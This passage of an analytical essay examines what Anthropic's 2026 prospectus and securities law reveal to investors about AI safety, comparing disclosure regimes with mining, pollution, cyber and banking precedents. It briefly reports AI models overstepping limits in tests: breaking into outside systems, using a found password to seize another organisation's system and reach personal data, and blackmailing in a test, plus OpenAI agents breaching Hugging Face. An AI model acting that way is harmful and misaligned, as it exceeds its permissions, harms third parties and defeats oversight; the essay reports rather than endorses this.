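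The prospectus is more specific about accidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that four of Anthropic's models reached outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours. One model kept working on an impossible task, found a stored password, used it to take control of another organisation's system and reached someone's personal data. At most the details were new, although NDTV called the failures previously undisclosed. Anthropic had announced three break-ins in July, also explaining that a test had been left connected to the internet, and Reuters reported a fourth in September.

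Anthropic's IPO filing seems to have disclosed something new, a pause in training. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for a new flagship model by more than a month while it strengthened its protections against theft. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it protects its models' weights, but not to announce that it has stopped training to improve that protection. The delay matters to shareholders because Anthropic must pay for computing whether or not it has a new model to sell.

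The three regimes don't require developers to publish anything about insurance either. According to CBS News, Anthropic warns that a catastrophic accident may be more than any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," can cover. The warning is general, but shareholders can learn from it that the company might have to pay for much of the damage itself.

Anthropic also warns about everyday harms that fall outside the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. These harms include effects on mental health and particular dangers to children, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*. The company adds that it may discover a model's abilities only after release and may then have to withdraw or retrain it "at significant expense".

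The clearest facts about regulation concern the federal government. In June, the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company disabled them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Anthropic also warns that an accident at any developer could bring "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

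Investors can also learn from Anthropic's prospectus how its business plan fits its safety promises. In Zvi's reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models learn to improve their successors, and it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Its refusal to slow down alone is consistent with the conditional promises to delay in its Responsible Scaling Policy, but the prospectus gives the commercial reason for them.

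| Subject | In the prospectus | Already public? | Fact or warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | Concerns exist inside and outside the company | Yes, including Amodei's estimate | Warning |
| Blackmail by a model | Possible | Yes, with a test result | Warning |
| Help with weapons | The best models have relevant capabilities | Yes, with a test result | Fact, without a figure |
| Code written by AI | "A large and growing share" | Yes, with a figure | Fact, without a figure |
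| Break-ins during tests | Four models, 10 to 34 hours | Mostly | Specific fact |
| Pause in training | More than a month | Apparently not | Specific fact |
| Insurance | May be insufficient | Not required by the three regimes | Warning |
| Export restrictions | Two models disabled for a time | Yes | Specific fact |
| New regulation | Could follow any developer's accident | Yes, as a general risk | Warning |

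### What a false statement in a prospectus could cost

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets people who bought shares in a public offering sue over the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. They must show that it misstated a material fact, meaning one that matters to investors, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission, and usually don't have to prove that they read the filing. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, but the company can't use that defence.

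For a buyer who still owns the shares, the basic calculation is:

damages per share = (price paid or offering price, whichever is lower) − value when the buyer sues

The company can reduce the damages by proving that part of the fall had another cause. Suppose a company sells shares at $100 and the price drops to $90 when investors learn that it lied about its security. Someone who bought in the offering could claim $10 a share. If the price had instead risen to $130 before falling to $105, someone who bought at $130 could claim nothing under Section 11, because the shares would still be worth more than the offering price.

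If all the buyers in Anthropic's $81.3 billion offering could claim a 10% loss, their claims would total $8.13 billion, more than 8,000 times SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. Shareholders can also sue without waiting for an attorney general.

The SEC's general antifraud rule, Rule 10b-5, covers more statements but is harder for investors to use. It applies to false or misleading statements connected with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in an unlisted company. An investor who sues must prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it, that the investor relied on the statement, and that it caused a loss. Where shares trade in an efficient market, courts can presume that investors relied on the statement by relying on the price. OpenAI's shares don't trade in such a market, so its investors would normally have to prove direct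 reliance on the statement. The SEC can enforce the rule without proving reliance or loss.

Investors can't use SEC Rule 10b-5 to make a company disclose everything it knows. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that they can't bring a private claim for pure silence under the rule's ban on misleading statements. They can still sue over a half-truth, such as announcing that a model passed nine safety tests without saying that it failed the tenth and most important one.

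### Material to whom?

A fact is material under the Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely it is and how much it would affect the company. Safety problems are often uncertain events, and their importance to shareholders depends partly on what else the company owns.

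Suppose, with invented figures, that two companies are each worth $2 trillion. One only makes AI models. The other has an AI business worth $200 billion and makes the rest of its money elsewhere. Each finds a weakness in its model that raises the chance of a disastrous accident from 1% to 4%, and the accident would destroy half the value of the AI business:

- AI company: 0.03 × $1 trillion = $30 billion, or 1.5% of its value;
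- diversified company: 0.03 × $100 billion = $3 billion, or 0.15% of its value.

There is no fixed percentage threshold for materiality, but the diversified company would have a much better argument for leaving the weakness out of its filings, even if both companies put the public in equal danger.

This may partly explain why SpaceX, which owns xAI, wrote less about risk. Wang and Soni counted about 38 pages of risk factors in the 277-page main body of SpaceX's prospectus, or 14%, compared with 80 of 261 pages, or 31%, in Anthropic's draft. SpaceX's 38 pages covered rockets and satellites as well as AI. A company can write more about risk because it is more candid, more dependent on one product or more afraid of lawsuits, so the difference isn't evidence that xAI is safer. Outside experts gave xAI an F for safety in the summer.

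SB 53 has no such exemption for large parent companies. It requires transparency reports even when a model is a tiny part of the parent's business. So the law probably adds more information for shareholders in SpaceX, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft than for shareholders in Anthropic, who can expect its securities filings to discuss AI safety at length.

### Cyber incidents at listed companies

SEC rules adopted in 2023 require listed American companies to publicly disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. Companies must make that decision without unreasonable delay, and the disclosure must describe the incident and its likely effect on the company. The US Attorney General can postpone disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety.

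This rule would help investors if someone stole a model's weights, because none of the three regimes requires a developer to tell the public about a theft. If someone stole the weights of Anthropic's best model, the theft would almost certainly be material, so Anthropic would have to disclose it publicly.

The four days can start well after the company discovers the incident. Suppose Anthropic found a theft on Monday the 1st and reasonably needed two weeks to establish what was missing. If it decided on Monday the 15th that the theft was material, its report would be due on Friday the 19th, 18 days after the discovery.

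The rule would probably not have covered Claude's break-ins. The SEC defines an incident as one that endangers the reporting company's own systems and information, and Claude entered other organisations' systems. A listed victim might have had to report the attack, but the developer of the model that carried it out might not have had to. The rule also does not cover a failed safety test or a model that deceives its overseers, unless the event also endangers the company's systems. A listed company might wait until its next regular report to disclose such a problem.

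### When a framework could become evidence of fraud

Suppose a listed developer states in its framework that outsiders test every model for biological risks before release. Executives know that nobody tested the latest one. A newspaper finds out and the shares fall 8%. Shareholders can't collect SB 53's penalty for false statements, but they could sue under Rule 10b-5. They would argue that the company knowingly made a false statement, that investors believed it, and that the fall in price shows both that the statement was important and what the lie cost them.

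The developer could argue that it wrote the framework for regulators and the public, so the statement had no connection with share trading. It could also argue that the statement described its general policy, or that the shares fell because investors expected a lawsuit, not because they cared about the test. Courts also dismiss claims over statements too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, such as "safety is our highest priority".

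The nearest precedent may come from coal mining. After an explosion at a Massey Energy mine killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders sued over the company's statements about its safety record. In 2012 a federal court in West Virginia let the case go ahead, including claims based on the company's social responsibility reports. The parties settled for $265 million before the court reached a final judgment. The case suggests that a safety document can matter under securities law even if the company didn't write it for investors. However, Massey's accident rates were easier to check than a judgment that an AI model can't evade monitoring.

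No court appears to have decided whether investors can sue over a false statement in a frontier AI framework or system card. The law is also unsettled on when an AI safety test is material, and on whether a company misleads investors by publishing a good result without disclosing doubts about the test.

It would be harder to sue over a broken promise than over a false statement of fact. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safety requirements, ASL-4, by the time its models reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 without the detailed warning-sign tests it had originally promised for ASL-4. Anthropic replied that it had changed the policy in October 2024 and that the current version did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. A promise isn't false just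 because the company later changes its mind. Someone who sued over it would probably have to show that Anthropic never meant to keep it, or still presented it as current after dropping it. Publishing each change therefore helps readers and gives the company some legal protection.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement, so it doesn't apply to a mistake in a framework on a company's website. If the company repeats the mistake in its prospectus, which is part of the registration statement, buyers can sue without proving that anyone lied. Lawyers therefore have good reason to leave specific safety claims out of the prospectus.

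### Whether liability makes warnings more informative

Critics can argue that many of the warnings tell investors little. Anthropic's risk factors take up 69,800 words (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*), which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. A careful developer and a careless one could both truthfully warn that their models might cause serious harm, so the warning barely helps an investor tell them apart. Warnings also help a company defend itself in court, so its lawyers will tend to add one for every danger they can think of.

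Chakravorti objects that the prospectus includes harm to other people only when it might cost Anthropic money. He wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else. He also notes Anthropic's warning that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". If frank statements about danger help people sue, liability could discourage companies from making them.

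A commentary on the website The State of AI argues the opposite. It says Anthropic spent years warning about existential risk when the warnings had little downside and helped it stand out as the safety-conscious company. In a prospectus, management makes these statements "under liability", so it has to take more care over them.

Anthropic writes in its filing that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", ABC News reports. A company trying only to reassure its customers would have left out "have been". In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet over risk disclosures that did not mention a privacy flaw the company had already found in Google+, its social network. The court reasoned that warning that something could happen may mislead investors if it has already happened. Investors can therefore learn more from the past events a company discloses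 in its prospectus than from the number of risks it lists.

Liability gives a company a reason to avoid false statements, but the company can do so by leaving out a number as well as by checking it. Anthropic voluntarily published the 84% blackmail result and the 80% share of code in documents that carry less legal risk than securities filings. Investors are better off reading both kinds of document and asking the company about any figure that appears in a system card but not in its filings.

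### What OpenAI's shareholders can read

OpenAI's shareholders don't have a prospectus to read. American companies can sell shares privately to wealthy individuals and institutions without giving them any standard disclosure document, although the antifraud rule still applies. Investors too small to negotiate for information mostly have to rely on what OpenAI publishes and on a few general rights in company law.

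OpenAI's business is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware lets shareholders inspect certain records, including board minutes and annual accounts, if they have a proper purpose. Changes to the law in 2025 narrowed the range of records they can usually get. A shareholder who wanted to investigate how managers handled the Hugging Face breach would need some credible evidence of wrongdoing, might have to go to court, and might have to keep the records confidential.

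OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must balance their shareholders' interests with a public purpose. Delaware requires such companies to give shareholders a statement at least every two years on how they have served that purpose. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results.

People who invested through a bank may not have these rights, because if the bank pooled their money in a fund, the fund is probably the shareholder. Such funds also help explain how a company can have many backers without filing public reports. An unlisted company must generally start reporting to the SEC when a class of its shares has at least 2,000 direct holders, or at least 500 who don't meet the SEC's tests of wealth or expertise, but a fund with a thousand investors normally counts as one holder.

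The table compares what the two companies' shareholders can expect.

| Information | Anthropic shareholder | OpenAI shareholder without special rights | Do the three regimes supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company manages catastrophic risk | Framework | Framework | Yes |
| Risk assessment of a new model | Transparency report | Transparency report | Yes, in summary |
| Theft of model weights | Public report if material | No right to be told | No |
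| Cost of a safety-related pause | Securities filings if material | No right to be told | No |
| Gaps in insurance | Prospectus | No right to be told | No |
| Accounts | Regular public filings | Annual accounts, on a justified request | No |

The state laws therefore make the biggest difference for OpenAI's smaller shareholders. Frameworks and transparency reports are the main safety documents the law entitles them to read, but these documents contain no information about whether the company could cover the cost of an accident.

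A small OpenAI shareholder can also know much less than a large one. Once a company is listed, the SEC's Regulation FD generally stops it from giving important information to some investors unless it also tells the public or those investors agree to keep it confidential. OpenAI doesn't yet have to follow that rule, so it could give one investor a full account of a failed test and another only what is on its website.

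Listing would narrow this gap, but not immediately. The SEC lets a company submit a draft prospectus privately and publish it shortly before marketing the shares. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft on 1 June. The public first saw the prospectus on 26 October, 147 days later, and trading began 24 days after that. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027, so investors in its current funding round may have to decide without a public prospectus.

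## Whether investors act on safety data they are given

There is little evidence so far on whether investors act on AI safety data. By 4 December 2026 Anthropic's shares had traded on only eleven days, and a system card would hardly move the price of a company as large and varied as Alphabet. Other industries have published safety data for decades, and researchers have measured how share and bond prices responded.

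### Mine safety: old facts in a new place

After the 2010 explosion at Massey Energy's mine, Congress added a section on mine safety to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. Companies that own American mines and report to the SEC must include their safety records in their annual and quarterly reports. They must also file a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, within four business days of receiving an "imminent danger order" from a federal inspector.

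Investors could already find all of this on the federal mine regulator's website, which had published inspection results since 2000, usually within 24 hours. Researchers could therefore measure what happened when companies repeated public information in a document that investors read.

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used data from 2002 to 2013 to compare 2,726 mines whose owners had to report with 23,533 mines whose owners did not. After the law, the reporting companies' mines had 11% fewer safety citations per inspection hour and 13% fewer injuries, relative to the other mines. Productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The final version, *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (2017), reached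 the same main conclusions.

To see whether investors had reacted, the researchers collected 206 of the urgent filings and calculated an abnormal return for each:

abnormal return = change in the company's share price − change in the market over the same days

The average abnormal return over two days was −0.41%. This evidence is fairly weak, since chance alone would produce a result that strong up to one time in ten. The fall was clearer for coal mines, at 0.77%, and indistinguishable from zero for other mines. Among companies that filed more than once, shares fell 2.02% after the first filing and 0.55% after later ones, which would fit the first filing alerting investors to a problem they had overlooked.

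Before the law, the regulator posted 551 danger orders on its website, and share prices barely moved in the five trading days after each order. Once the law required companies to file the news with the SEC as well, share prices fell by an average of 0.70% over the same number of days. The difference suggests that many investors weren't reading the website, though they may have reacted to it too slowly for a five-day window to detect.

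Mutual funds behaved similarly, cutting their holdings by 0.7% more in quarters when a danger order appeared on the website, and by a further 0.9% when the company also filed an 8-K. Funds that described themselves as socially responsible cut theirs by 15.7% more than other funds did. But there were only 46 of these funds, and they owned about 0.3% of the average company, so their sales could not explain much of the fall in price.

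Christensen and colleagues think the SEC filings helped partly because mines often belong to subsidiaries with unfamiliar names. Readers of the regulator's website had to work out who the parent company was, while the filings linked each mine to its parent. SB 53's frameworks and transparency reports go on developers' own websites, so they are more like the regulator's postings than the SEC filings. The comparison is imperfect because journalists and researchers follow new AI models far more closely than mine inspections.

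The mining rule also has no materiality threshold, so Berkshire Hathaway, a conglomerate best known for insurance and investments, had to report on mines that belonged to one of its power companies. A similar rule for AI would stop Alphabet or SpaceX from leaving out a bad safety result on the grounds that it is immaterial.

### The first pollution figures

In June 1989 the US Environmental Protection Agency published the first Toxics Release Inventory, which used companies' own figures to list how much of each toxic chemical individual factories had released. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that the reporting companies' shares fell that day by more than ordinary market movements would explain. The average company lost $4.1 million in value, and journalists were more likely to write about companies that reported larger releases.

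*Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most on the day Toxics Release Inventory data was released later cut their emissions more than others in their industries. This is consistent with pressure from shareholders, but neighbours and regulators may also have pressed these companies hardest, so the fall in price might not have caused the cuts. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) found that market reactions to later releases varied between three heavily polluting industries.

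The pollution figures moved stock prices even though no outsider had measured them. They were quantities of named chemicals, so a reader could see which of two factories had released more. They were also a surprise, because the public had never had such a list. The first reports under SB 53 were less likely to surprise investors, because the leading developers were already publishing system cards.

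### Cyber incidents

Evidence from the SEC's rule on cyber incidents, which would cover a theft of model weights, is less consistent. *Market Reactions to Material Cybersecurity Incidents* (Block, 2025) examined 54 filings that 36 companies made under the rule by November 2025. Share prices fell by an average of 3.07% between the day before the filing and five trading days after it. Shares in companies worth less than $2 billion fell 7.49% on average, while shares in larger companies rose 0.43%.

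Any listed frontier developer would belong in the second group, so Block's results suggest that the developer's shares might not react much to a typical incident. But the study is a single-author preprint, and it uses raw price changes without subtracting the market's movement.

Other studies also found small effects. According to Intelligize's *Cyber Disclosure Rules Yet to Cause Market Declines Once Feared*, the communications firm FGS Global studied 43 companies that disclosed incidents between December 2023 and September 2024. Their shares fell by an average of 0.7% on the first trading day and 2.1% over the first week, though shares in 16 of the companies rose by more than 0.5%. *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, a preprint on incidents from 2012 to 2022, found no statistically significant effect across the market. It corrected for higher price volatility around an incident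 and for the tendency of different companies' shares to move together, both of which can make a chance movement look like a reaction.

Investors may have reacted weakly because companies told them little about the incidents and gave them no reason to sell. Debevoise (2025), a law firm, noted a flurry of filings in early 2024 in which companies said the incident had not materially affected their finances. Another law firm, Greenberg Traurig (2025), found that early filers gave only high-level information.

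Where a disclosure is published also seems to affect how investors respond. *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosures and Capital Markets* (2026), a University of Washington doctoral thesis, found that share prices reacted more strongly to 8-K filings about breaches than to other breach notices, even after accounting for the severity of the incidents.

The same SEC rule requires companies to describe each year how they manage cyber risk, much as frontier AI frameworks do for catastrophic risk. Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of these descriptions from 2024. Their length, repetitiveness and specificity varied, and company size and financial performance were among the main reasons. Investors who take a detailed framework as a sign of careful management might therefore be rewarding a company for its size and legal resources.

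Investors react more when the news is worse and the company didn't volunteer it. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared cyber-attacks from 2010 to 2015 that companies announced with attacks that outsiders exposed in *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). Share prices fell 0.72% in the month after a company's own announcement and 3.56% in the month after an exposure. They concluded that companies had tended to hide the more severe attacks. Part of the gap could also be a penalty for concealment, but either explanation implies that investors were paying attention. A study limited to incidents AI developers chose to announce would therefore probably underestimate how much investors care.

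### What bank examiners knew before the market

Under the government view, officials receive the most valuable information and investors benefit later. Banking offers a way to test this. Government examiners visit each American bank every 12 to 18 months and rate it from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient), and only regulators and a few of the bank's top officials know the rating.

DeYoung, Flannery and colleagues (1998), in *The Informational Advantage of Specialized Monitors*, obtained the ratings of 1,079 national banks. They first estimated what rating an outsider would have expected from each bank's published accounts, using its size, profits, debts, bad loans and exposure to interest rates. The difference was their measure of what only the examiners knew:

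private information = actual rating − expected rating

Suppose a bank's accounts imply a 60% chance of a rating of 2 and a 40% chance of a 3. The expected rating is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 3, or 2.4. If the examiners give the bank a 4, the private information is +1.6, which is bad news.

The researchers then tracked, from 1989 to 1995, bonds issued by the 61 companies that owned these banks. Holders of these bonds are among the last creditors to be repaid if the company fails. The researchers measured the premium, which is the extra interest investors demanded over what government debt paid. When the examiners' bad news was one standard deviation worse, the premium was about 0.28 percentage points higher in the same quarter, or 13% above its average. Bad news up to four months old also helped predict further increases as much as nine months ahead. Good news didn't help predict changes in the premium,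 probably because the banks had already announced it.

The ratings stayed secret, but the problems behind them gradually emerged as examiners made banks record bad loans in their accounts and private analysts found some of the problems on their own. The published version of DeYoung's *The Information Content of Bank Exam Ratings and Subordinated Debt Prices* (2001) also found that investors priced in the action regulators were likely to take. The 1998 draft had found almost no sign of this, so this result is less certain than the finding that examiners knew more than the market.

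These results support the idea that a regulator's private files can contain information worth money to investors, but they give less reason to expect the same of filings under SB 53. Bank examiners read the loan files and reached their own judgement, while Cal OES receives summaries that developers write. A bank must also record a bad loan in its accounts, but a developer has no equivalent entry for a model that can evade its monitoring. California's officials may therefore know less than bank examiners did, and what they know has no regular way of affecting the share price. The EU's AI Office is closer to a bank examiner because the Commission can test a model itself.

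DeYoung and colleagues studied bonds because bondholders, like examiners, worry mainly about failure, while shareholders also gain if the company does extremely well. An earlier study they describe found that supervisors' ratings explained an extra 4.1% of the variation in bond ratings but only an extra 1.6% of the variation in measures of shareholders' behaviour. People who buy shares in AI companies mostly hope for enormous growth, so they may care less about a safety warning than a lender would.

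### How the three regimes compare

A common unit, a named company, a regular timetable and measurement by an outsider might explain why investors could use some of these data.

| Data | Common unit? | Company publicly named? | Timetable | Who measures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine-safety records | Yes, citations and orders | Yes | Quarterly, and four business days after a danger order | Federal inspectors |
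| Toxics Release Inventory | Yes, amounts of each chemical | Yes | Yearly | The company |
| Cyber-incident filings | No | Yes | Four business days after the company decides an incident is material | The company |
| Bank examination ratings | Yes, 1 to 5 | No | Every 12 to 18 months | Government examiners |
| SB 53: published documents | No | Yes | Yearly review of frameworks; a report with each new model | Mostly the company |
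| SB 53: annual incident report | A count of incidents | No | Yearly from 2027 | Developers report and Cal OES reviews |
| RAISE Act: published documents | No, unless DIGIT creates one | Yes | As in California, from 2027 | Mostly the company |
| RAISE Act: annual incident report | A count of incidents | No | Yearly from 2028 | Developers report and DIGIT compiles |
| EU Code: published summaries | No | Yes, if the company has to publish | No regular date | The company, often with outside evaluators |

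The mining, pollution and banking data all had common units, while the cyber filings, which produced the least consistent results, did not. Four cases can't prove that units made the difference, but they probably help, because an investor can rank two companies by danger orders or tonnes of a chemical without understanding mining or chemistry. None of the three AI regimes requires developers to report a safety result in a common unit.

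SB 53 and the RAISE Act identify the company in documents it writes about itself, but not in the incident counts. Those counts are the closest equivalent in either law to a danger order, so that is where investors would find the company's name most useful. The EU Code also keeps its incident reports confidential.

Publication dates make investors' reactions to safety data harder to measure. Every company's first pollution figures came out together and contained no good news about sales, but a developer normally publishes a transparency report on the day it launches a model. If the share price rises 3%, investors may have liked the product, the safety results or both. A researcher would struggle to separate the two, and so would a manager trying to learn whether shareholders valued the safety work.

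The EU Code comes closest to the mining and banking systems on outside measurement, since it normally requires independent evaluators for the riskiest models. But the evaluators' findings may never become public, whereas the mine inspectors' findings appeared under the company's name within days.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic sold its shares within months of disclosing break-ins by its models and within weeks of disclosing a pause in training. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that investors also knew of a lawsuit in which advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm.

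Demand was still strong. Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share on 10 November. Eight days later it set the price at $83 and increased the number of shares on offer from 825 million to 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook told The National for *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.25% that day, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*.

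The first-day rise in Anthropic's shares, from $83 to $97.17, is almost no evidence of whether investors ignored the break-ins, because buyers had known of the incidents for weeks before Anthropic set the price. The rise shows that Anthropic and its banks sold the shares for less than the market would pay. Companies often do this to make sure that an offering sells.

The offer price itself could have included a discount for safety. Suppose, with invented figures, that a share is worth $100 if a developer avoids a serious accident and $20 if it doesn't, and investors put the chance of an accident at 5%:

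0.95 × $100 + 0.05 × $20 = $96

News of break-ins then leads them to double the chance to 10%. Over the same months, sales grow so fast that the share would be worth $115 without an accident:

0.90 × $115 + 0.10 × $20 = $105.50

The price has risen by almost 10%, although investors took the safety news fully into account. Without the break-ins it would have been $110.25, but nobody can observe this hypothetical price, or the $4.75 a share that the news cost shareholders. Anthropic's real sales were growing quickly, with third-quarter revenue 47% above the second quarter's, according to The Tech Portal.

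Order totals also leave out investors who stay away. Anthropic received orders for six times the shares available. If safety worries had put off a fifth of the demand, the figure would have been 7.5 times without those worries, and Anthropic could have sold every share either way.

One day of trading is also far too noisy to reveal an effect of the size found in other industries. A fall of 0.41%, the average after a mine receives a danger order, would be about 40 cents on a $97.17 share. Anthropic's price ranged from $92.72 to $115.10 on its first day, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic closes its first session at $97.17*. Professional valuations differed too. PitchBook estimated $79 a share, and the research firm Morningstar estimated $92.

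The drop in valuation before the listing is no better than the first-day rise as evidence of how investors responded to the disclosed risks. People had discussed a valuation of $2 trillion in early October, before the prospectus appeared, and the offer price later implied only about $1.5 trillion. The prospectus's long list of risks could have contributed to the drop, but Moran reports that AI shares in general had weakened in the weeks before the listing because of worries about spending and demand.

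Investors also bought the shares knowing that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in a September essay that the industry should slow down. On the day of the listing, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and releasing models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Some buyers may have found this reassuring, and others may not have believed it. A delay to a major release would be a better test, because the share price could then react to a specific cost.

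### OpenAI's funding after the breach

OpenAI's valuation rose 47%, to $1.25 trillion, between March and early November 2026, even though its agents broke into Hugging Face during that period. By the start of December, OpenAI was meeting resistance as it tried to complete the funding round at the higher valuation.

Neither fact isolates the effect of the breach. OpenAI's business could have grown enough to outweigh a safety discount, as in the example above. California sued the company shortly before the reports of resistance, but investors were also becoming more cautious about AI shares then.

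A private company's valuation is also a poor guide to how its backers see risk. Investors in private rounds often negotiate protections, such as the right to get their money back before other shareholders if the company fails or is sold at a low price. Two investors could therefore pay the same price per share while one carried much less risk. Large backers may also have acted on what OpenAI told them privately about the breach.

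### Whether investors cite the published documents

None of the investors and analysts quoted in reports of Anthropic's listing mentioned a frontier AI framework, a transparency report or anything published under the EU Code. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that Anthropic would "garner a large slice of the opportunity". In The National, PitchBook's analyst discussed the price, and Vijay Valecha of Century Financial discussed what the listing meant for AI shares. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management told investors not to read the day's fall in other technology shares as a verdict on AI, according to Asianet Newsable.

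A few remarks to reporters on a busy day are weak evidence about what a fund's analysts read before ordering shares. An analyst could use a system card to estimate the chance of a delayed release and never mention it in public. It would be stronger evidence if a rating agency cited a framework when changing a developer's credit rating, or if a fund gave a transparency report as its reason for selling. Shareholder proposals could also refer to these documents, but Anthropic's new shareholders have hardly had time to put one to a vote, and the founders hold a majority of the votes, which would normally be enough to defeat it.
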